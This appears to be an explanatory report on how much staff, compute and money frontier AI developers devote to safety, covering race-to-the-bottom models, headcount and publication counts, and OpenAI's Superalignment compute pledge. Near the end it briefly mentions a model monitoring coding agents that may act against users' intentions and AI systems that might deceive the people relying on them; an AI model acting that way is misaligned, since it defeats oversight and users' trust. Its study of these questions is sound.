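# Safety team resources at AI companies and the competitive cost of spending on safety alone

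## What safety teams do and why spending on them might cost a company its place

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs safety teams, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's models might do. The companies compete hard for customers and for the technical lead, and several researchers argue that this competition leads each company to spend less on safety than it would otherwise choose.

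Safety teams do several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend, which is difficult because the mathematical objective used in training captures only part of that intention. Interpretability researchers study the model's billions of numerical parameters to explain why it produces a particular output. Teams also test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, often through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Misuse safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, keep users from using those abilities. Security work protects the model from theft and tampering.

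The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, surveys most of these methods and stresses that they are immature. Researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and tests before release do not reliably catch dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ties the size of the risk to much the same activities. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it depends on the safeguards developers build and test, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

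Safety work needs the same resources as product work, including staff, computing power, money and time before release. Researchers who can train large models can usually do either kind of work, and a chip running a safety experiment is unavailable for training the next model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and found that it had grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Even a rich company has limited money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its public share sale. He counted $131 billion on hand, against commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. A company also cannot use money to recover the weeks when a rival's model was on sale and its own was still in testing.

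### Two separate claims

People who complain about safety spending tend to claim both that safety teams are short of resources and that a company that corrected the shortage alone would fall behind its rivals. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

Singapore convened a meeting of researchers in May 2026 out of concern about a shortage of resources for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that revenues from frontier models had grown by over 400% in a year, and that the organisers wanted public and private investment that would let safety research keep pace with capabilities. On competition, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

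A safety team might lack staff because managers underrate the danger or because few people have the skills, and in either case hiring more might not hurt the company's competitive position. A company might also fund its safety team generously and lose sales as a result. The remedy for a shortage depends on its cause. A company's own board can end a shortage caused by neglect inside the company. But if rivals' conduct causes the shortage, even a willing board faces a real loss from unilateral restraint (a safety measure or slowdown that one developer adopts while its rivals do not), which strengthens the case for a common rule that binds every competing developer equally. Staff counts and budgets help show whether there is a shortage, but assessing the competitive loss requires comparing companies, or one company's fortunes before and after it spent more.

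### How safety could cost a company, and how it could pay

The argument that competition erodes safety goes back at least to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, later examined it as a problem of cooperation between companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They begin with what economists might call a safety tax, the money, speed or product quality a developer gives up to adopt a safety measure. The most obvious part of this tax is the effort diverted to curating data, testing systems and studying their social effects, which could have gone into building a more capable system sooner.

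Delay may hurt a company more than the expense of the safety work, because the first company to market can win customers who later find it troublesome to switch, keep its methods secret, and secure chips, data and talent before they become scarce. Safety can also make the product less useful, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. Finally, a careful company will refuse some business. Askell and colleagues had in mind facial recognition that threatens civil liberties. In a later case, Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that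 the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

The size of the tax depends on premises that Askell and colleagues state. Delay hurts a company only if moving first is an advantage, and they acknowledge that it may not be, since a company that arrives later can free-ride on the leader's research, knows more about the market and faces more settled regulation. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of the pioneer, and they present their own paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage. The claim that safety spending diverts resources from development rests on a narrower assumption, stated in a footnote, that investment in safety adds less to development speed than the other investments a company could make, even if it adds something. Alignment research that makes a model better at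 doing what its users mean plausibly also helps to sell it, so the assumption seems more likely to hold for security or weapons-related testing than for alignment.

Safety can also earn money. Customers who can judge how safe a product is will pay more for a safer one, while failures damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits and burdensome regulation. Safety may help with recruitment too, since Askell and colleagues cite evidence that employees of technology companies care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. Having fewer accidents is also valuable in itself. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could raise the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or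 reputational harm". But most buyers cannot inspect a large neural network for faults, so they cannot tell which products are safer and worth paying more for.

### Externalities and the race to the bottom

Even well-informed customers would reward a company only for sparing them harm, and much of the harm from AI may fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the decision-maker therefore doesn't take into account. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. For AI, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets someone create intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, rather than the developer or the paying user.

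The same survey sets out the market-failure argument that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Liability law might strengthen the incentive, but it is unclear how well existing law applies, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders and users, and outsiders lack full information about how companies manage risk. Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a developer which delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. They see a similar pressure between countries. They do not estimate the size of the disadvantage.

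A company cannot lose more than it has, so its owners would bear only part of the damage from a very large disaster. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion, but the expected loss to the company's owners is at most $1 billion, and a purely financial calculation would justify a safety budget to match the smaller number. Insurance may not cover the difference. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, in a passage Nolan quotes, that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

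Some of the spillover from a company's safety spending benefits its rivals. Ortutay notes that Anthropic also listed a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI as a risk to its own business. If one developer's accident can hurt all of them, the others benefit from its caution without paying for it. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that each company gains when its competitors improve their security but would prefer to avoid the expense itself.

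Externalities would hold down safety spending even at a company with no competitors. Competition can also cause a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety in response to one another until all are less safe than each would prefer. Askell and colleagues describe a company that trims its safety work to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others trim too. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with riskier products. If the process went far enough, even the winner could be left with a system barely worth having built.

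This is a collective action problem, in which all the participants would do better if they cooperated, but each believes it gains by not cooperating. In the safety case, the public loses along with the companies, whereas in a price war, which is also a collective action problem, customers benefit from lower prices.

Drug makers also race to market, but they generally don't cut safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the minimum standard of safety across the industry. Grey and Segerie add that doctors and patients strongly prefer medicines with a proven record, whereas buyers of AI struggle to evaluate safety and may put features first. On this account, competition leads to a race to the bottom only where nothing maintains a minimum standard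 of safety.

### A two-company example

In a small example, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to invest in safety or skip it. The outcome depends heavily on the size of the rewards. The table gives A's results in points under three assumptions, and B's results mirror them.

| Choices | No reward for safety | Reward of 3 for any company that invests | Gain of 3 only if both invest |
|---|---|---|---|
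| Both invest | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| A invests, B skips | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A skips, B invests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither invests | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With no reward for safety, A does 2 points better by skipping, whatever B does. If B invests, A gets 8 by investing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 3 by investing and 5 by skipping. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 5, when both could have had 8 by investing. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own, and the companies can reach it without being reckless or ignorant.

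Now suppose customers, recruits or regulators give 3 points to any company that invests. If B invests, A gets 11 by investing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 6 by investing and 5 by skipping. Investing is better whatever the rival does, so the collective action problem disappears. This works for any reward above 2 points but not for a smaller one. A fine of 3 points for skipping would also make investing better, but both companies would end up with 8 points instead of 11.

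Askell and colleagues state the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B investing. Write *a* for A's result when both invest, *b* when A invests alone, *c* when A skips alone and *d* when neither invests. A should invest if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

They conclude that five factors favour cooperation: greater trust (a higher *p*), a larger gain from joint investment (*a*), a smaller loss for a company that invests alone (*b*), a smaller gain for a company that skips investment while its rival invests (*c*), and a worse result when everyone skips it (*d*).

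The effect of one factor can depend on another. Without a reward, the left side of the condition is 3 + 5*p* and the right side is 5 + 5*p*, so A skips however much it trusts B. Promises and openness between the companies make no difference in that case unless they also change the payoffs. In the last column, the gain arrives only if both companies invest, as it might if the benefit were an industry free of scandals. The left side is then 3 + 8*p*, so A should invest if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

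Real companies differ from A and B in ways that can make the problem easier or harder. They meet repeatedly, so they can reward good conduct and punish bad, which is why Askell and colleagues think a single-round model makes the problem look worse than it is. But companies can also invest more or less in safety, cannot always see what their rivals are doing, and may neglect safety without ever having decided to. Economists and modellers have built some of these features into formal race models. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

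The dispute is over which column describes the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. That strategy needs something like the reward in the middle column. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share is dangerous, but observes that Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, was winning it. One company's success is only weak evidence for the strategy, since Anthropic might have led for other reasons or might have led by more with a smaller safety effort. The lead was also not secure, as Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter.

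Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company would not adopt pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability progress so that safety work can keep up, unless the rest of the industry did too. In his reading, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A month later, Amodei's second essay listed voluntary steps the company had taken towards pacing, so the refusal was not absolute.

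These positions are easier to reconcile if the payoffs depend on the safety measure. A larger interpretability team takes a small part of a company's resources and may help with hiring and reputation, so a modest reward could justify it. A long halt in training gives up months of progress while competitors continue, so the reward would have to be far larger. The same developer could therefore face the payoffs in the middle column when it hires safety researchers and those in the first column when it considers halting training.

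## Counts of safety staff and safety publications

Frontier developers seldom disclose how many people they employ on safety. The most direct attempt to find out is a survey in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In April 2026 the institute asked nine companies how many full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers worked on teams devoted mainly to technical safety research. It told them to count each person once and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards, from longer-term research.

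Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects. Anthropic said it began as a safety research lab and listed teams for alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards. Meta also named teams. These lists show that a company does some work of each kind, but not how many people do it.

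### Estimates from outside the companies

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives what she calls a rough estimate of how many people work on AI safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mentat says that Olson neither defined a safety role nor disclosed how she counted.

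The average hides large differences between the companies. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts OpenAI's workforce in March 2026 at about 4,500, so about 4.4% of its staff would have worked on safety. Olson (2026) reported in February, in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, the total given in that title. If all 170 people had worked at Anthropic, its share would have been 8.5%, but the real share must have been lower because Google DeepMind has safety researchers too. Intelligibberish gives Anthropic only about 1,500 employees, which would raise the maximum to 11%.

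A count of the whole AI safety field in September 2025 produced much smaller numbers for the same companies. It covered teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and its author estimated their size from websites and published research. The estimates were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85, compared with about 370 implied by Olson's figures. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference at OpenAI, so most of it probably comes from the count's narrower definition and the guesswork in its estimates. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* suggests a number in between. It describes an xAI team that worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and reports that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

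The 2025 count put the whole field at about 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed about one in seven of the technical group. Readers objected that the method misses safety researchers at universities and other organisations that don't present themselves as safety organisations, and the author agreed.

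### How the definition changes the share

The safety share of staff at the same company can be below 1% or close to 20%, depending on who counts as safety staff and which group they are compared with. The table below uses the approximate figures for OpenAI. Two assumptions are only for illustration: that researchers are a quarter of all staff, and that the figure of 200 leaves out another 300 people who work on security and abuse prevention.

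| People who count as safety staff | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 technical safety researchers | 4,500, all staff | 0.3% |
| 200, the broader estimate | 4,500, all staff | 4.4% |
| 200, the broader estimate | 1,125, research staff only | 17.8% |
| 500, with security and abuse prevention | 4,500, all staff | 11.1% |
| 200, with no further safety hiring | 8,000, planned staff at the end of 2026 | 2.5% |

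Security and abuse prevention staff also do safety work, but a company would need many of them anyway to guard its trade secrets and stop fraud. Their number is therefore a weaker measure of what a developer has given up for safety than the number of people studying alignment or interpretability.

As the companies build up their sales forces, it matters more whether safety staff are compared with all employees or with researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the jobs that leading developers were advertising in early March 2026 in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Sales and related jobs had grown in a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They did not report a separate figure for safety, and they warn that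 vacancies show which jobs a company wants to fill but not how many people it will hire, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 work on safety, and 1,000 other employees. If it hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share of all staff falls from 10% to 6.7%, while its safety share of research staff stays at 20%. The share of research staff is the better measure for judging competitive cost, because few of the new salespeople could have helped build a more capable model.

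Vacancies are a poor guide to how many researchers a company already has. If 7% of OpenAI's existing staff were researchers, there would be 315 of them, and Olson's 200 safety staff would equal 63% of that number. It is more likely that OpenAI hired many of its researchers earlier and now recruits mainly for other work, and that some of the 200 are not researchers.

Any percentage also goes out of date quickly. The Information reported that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic 300 in late 2023. By June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, Anthropic had roughly 5,000. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, an increase of 78% from March. To keep its safety share of staff at 4.4%, OpenAI would have needed about 155 more safety staff in nine months. According to the 2025 count, the number of technical safety researchers in the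 whole field had been growing by about 21% a year. A company growing as fast as OpenAI planned to might therefore struggle to hire enough specialists to keep its safety share steady, and would have to retrain people from other work.

### Departures and closed teams

The clearest recorded drop in a company's safety staff was at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. By August, about 16 remained. Those who left included John Schulman, a cofounder, and the two heads of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI then dissolved.

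Kokotajlo saw no coordinated walkout and thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. The count comes from Kokotajlo alone, a former employee who had become a critic of the company, and it excludes staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. He acknowledged that some Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

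A group of 30 would have been 3.9% of OpenAI's 770 employees in late 2023. That is close to the 4.4% implied by Olson's estimate for 2026, but Kokotajlo was counting only people who worked on long-term risks. The most comparable later figure is the 15 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. If that count and Kokotajlo's are both roughly right, OpenAI's long-term safety group stayed about the same size for a year after the departures, while the company grew several times over between 2023 and 2026. But the 2025 count was an outsider's guess, and OpenAI's 2026 survey answer lists projects on interpretability, alignment testing and deceptive behaviour that would be hard to staff with 15 people.

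In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had set up in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's founding mission of benefiting humanity. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that the team had seven members. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, told the newsletter Platformer that its research was "wrapping up", and took the title of chief futurist. According to Intelligibberish, the other members moved elsewhere in the company. Seven people are 3.5% of a safety staff of 200 and less than 0.2% of the company. If they continued to do safety work, the closure did not reduce the number of safety staff.

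Tech Brew describes several other departures in the same period. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about pressures to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January, accusing her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had earlier opposed a plan to let ChatGPT hold adult conversations.

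Each of these departures lowers the count by one at most, and only until the company fills the post. The departures may be more useful as testimony about how the companies make decisions. But Sharma did not say in the letter how much of the pressure came from competitors, and Hitzig complained about the incentives that advertising creates, which would exist even without close rivals.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the smallest safety effort that outsiders have described at a large American developer. Two people familiar with the company told the Washington Post that its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* reports that three people with safety duties then left within weeks: the head of product safety, the lead for safety in the later stages of training, and the lead for the model's personality and behaviour. Three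 departures could have emptied a team of that size, although the job titles suggest that some of the three worked outside it. Soon afterwards users employed Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of sexualised images of people without their consent.

xAI also lost cofounder Jimmy Ba in February 2026. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that he had led both research and safety. The Independent reported that the company was trying to hire more safety experts after the scandal. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence until early June and still found no sign of "a meaningful safety team".

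If safety staff were a large competitive burden, xAI should have gained from having so few, but the evidence that it did is mixed. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase", unable to move clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic despite working very fast. But the Independent noted that Grok had climbed to sixth place among free iPhone apps in the United States after Musk reportedly told engineers to pursue sexual features. xAI also entered the market later than OpenAI and Anthropic, so its position is weak evidence about the effect of its safety staffing.

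### Counting publications

Published research is easier to count than staff. For its index, the Future of Life Institute counted publications on technical safety that might help prevent large-scale harm from AI. It started with a list that Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, had compiled up to July 2025, then extended it to the end of May 2026 and added more companies. The list includes work on interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and methods for supervising very capable models. It excludes capability research, papers on models' factual errors, and model cards, the documents companies publish to describe new models.

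| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no safety papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Anthropic stands out more relative to its size than in the totals. It had about 2,000 employees in early 2026 and published one safety paper in 2025 for every 100 of them, compared with one for every 500 at OpenAI. Papers differ greatly in the effort behind them, and a company may keep its safety research private, so the counts reflect openness as well as effort.

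A company can publish more safety papers while safety falls as a share of everything it publishes. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure that share using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a program to collect each item's title and date, then used Gemini, a Google model, to assign each title probabilities for three topics (safety, capabilities and other). Finke rounded the safety probability to zero or one, so a title rated 55% likely to concern safety counted the same as one rated 99%. Finke then fitted a separate curve for each company to estimate how the share had changed over time.

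The safety share of publications had fallen markedly at Anthropic but was rising at OpenAI and, more slightly, at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its output around 2023, and that a newcomer judging by recent publications might rank it equal to OpenAI. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the study gives little support for any ranking.

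The decline at Anthropic may also be partly due to the choice of sources. When Finke posted the study for discussion, a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the program had not searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. If Anthropic had moved more of its safety writing to that blog over the years, the safety share of its main site would have fallen even if its research had not changed. Finke also suggested that the product side of the company might have begun to publish more. That would fit the institute's figures, in which Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

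Another reader pointed out that companies publish much of their safety research but keep most of their work on improving language models secret, so even a complete count of publications can overstate safety's share of research. If a developer completes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes those 10 along with 10 others, safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. Google DeepMind's figures have the opposite bias because the company publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications without taking anyone away from safety work on its main models.

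### Safety work outside safety teams

Musk answered complaints about xAI by saying that the whole staff shares responsibility for safety, a reply quoted in the title of MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). This has some merit as a general point about counting safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of product safety work. This training uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour, which can make the model more helpful as well as less harmful. The engineers who do it might be in a safety team at one company and a product team at another, and the first company would then report a larger safety staff for the same work.

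Musk's claim is less persuasive for xAI itself. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer, who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety. According to the suit, he was soon to present the issue to the company's leaders. People who left in a dispute have reasons to describe the company harshly, and Kim's allegations are unproven. But if a company relies on all its engineers for safety work, they need to be able to raise problems without losing their jobs.

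Headcounts also leave out people who are not employees and the AI models that now do part of the work. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time to work on safety questions. OpenAI told the institute that one of its most capable reasoning models reviews the activity of the coding agents its staff use, and alerts the company when an agent may have acted against a user's intentions or broken security rules. OpenAI also listed a project called "Automating Alignment". Anthropic publishes a frontier safety policy, which states which risks it tests for and how it will respond. In it, the company anticipates that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that such systems might also be able to deceive the people relying on them.

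Automation can speed up capability research in the same way. Two companies with the same ratio of safety researchers to other researchers could therefore devote very different amounts of work to safety, depending on how much computing power the safety researchers and the other researchers each have for running models.

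## Computing power and money: what was promised and what was given

Computing power (compute) can limit safety research more than staff numbers do. To study a large model, researchers have to run it, and sometimes retrain it under several conditions, on chips that other teams also want. Hiring more safety researchers may therefore make little difference if other teams keep the chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats a developer's computing power as one stock divided among capability research, safety research and customers.

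Computing power is scarce even for products. Greg Brockman said in an April 2026 interview with Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI would not have enough for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users. In 2024 OpenAI reassessed its internal computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request an extra allowance called flex compute, according to Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. A safety team under this system has to defend its share several times a year against teams with products to launch.

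What a company gives up for extra safety research depends on where the computing power comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, but gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. In one scenario, a developer going at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with the largest transfers early on, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. Gan also models a single developer under a regulator, so customers lose some service but cannot leave for a rival.

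### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

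The pledge was so large because the team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. When the team closed, it had about 25 members, roughly 3% of the 770 people OpenAI had employed in late 2023. If the team had received the whole pledge, its share of the July 2023 computing power would have been about six times its share of the staff.

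AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He left out the words "secured to date", which limited the pledge to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, far less than a fifth of everything it would use over four years. The word "secured" was also unclear, since it could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had contracted for but not yet received.

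The schedule was equally vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The table below works through these possibilities, assuming that the July 2023 stock could do 100 units of computing a year and that OpenAI's total then tripled every year. The growth rate comes from Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which puts the growth of OpenAI's spending on computing at about threefold a year. Spending is an imperfect stand-in for computing power. If computing gets cheaper, computing power grows faster than spending, and the shares fall more steeply than the table shows.

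| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | All four years (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the growing total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

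A fixed stock's share of total computing power halves each time the total doubles, so 20% becomes 1.25% after four doublings. With threefold annual growth, that takes about two and a half years. Alignment gets 80 units over the four years under the most generous schedule for the 2023 stock, and 20 under each of the other two. Someone who remembered the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would expect 800. OpenAI could therefore keep one version of its promise while providing a fortieth of what the public had understood.

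### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 stock of computing power. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

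Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented the company. They feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. They agreed on the main point and named the people involved. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The growth of OpenAI's total computing power does not explain the shortfall, because the sources compared the team's allocation with the stock of July 2023. If the team had held a fifth of that stock throughout, it would still have had about 8% of the larger total ten months later, assuming the same threefold growth. But the sources' testimony does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal pledge, which covers four years ending in July 2027. A schedule of 5% a year, or one that left most of the computing power to the fourth year, would also have kept the team far below 20% in its first ten months.

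Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work.

It is harder to say whether competition caused the refusals. Leike's complaint about products suggests commercial pressure played a part, but most of Kahn's sources also pointed to a conflict inside the company. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. The team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start.

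OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted the value of the research. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on future systems. A board that disagreed with that judgement, or wanted to protect the team from the conflict, could have given the team more computing power without waiting for any rival to do the same.

### OpenAI's later reading of the pledge

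US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would honour the commitment. The company replied that it had promised to use at least 20% of its secured computing resources for AI safety over several years. It said the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding the pledge.

The original announcement supports part of this. OpenAI described the Superalignment team as its "chief basic research bet" and expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised all the computing power to one group. But it did dedicate the 20% to aligning superintelligent systems, and it said the new team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. If OpenAI counts those efforts towards the pledge, it can meet the target partly with work it was already doing and had described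 separately.

The broader reading also makes the target easier to reach each year, because the company's ordinary safety operations grow with its products while the pledged amount stays fixed. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure that OpenAI gave in August 2026, when it had paused some of its frontier training. This 20% matches the figure in the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. It is a percentage of the compute used by the monitored work, so if that work uses 100 units, monitoring uses another 20, or a sixth of the total.

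Suppose OpenAI's computing power tripled every year from July 2023. By August 2026, a fifth of the July 2023 stock would be about 0.7% of the total. If OpenAI applied the new monitoring to only a twentieth of its computing work, the monitoring alone would use about 1% of the total. Under the broad reading, the company could be meeting the pledge for that year without giving alignment researchers any extra chips.

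### What companies disclose now

In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research its models carry out, how well staff can oversee AI agents, and where the company's computing power goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Research driven by AI itself used about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since AI systems can also do safety research.

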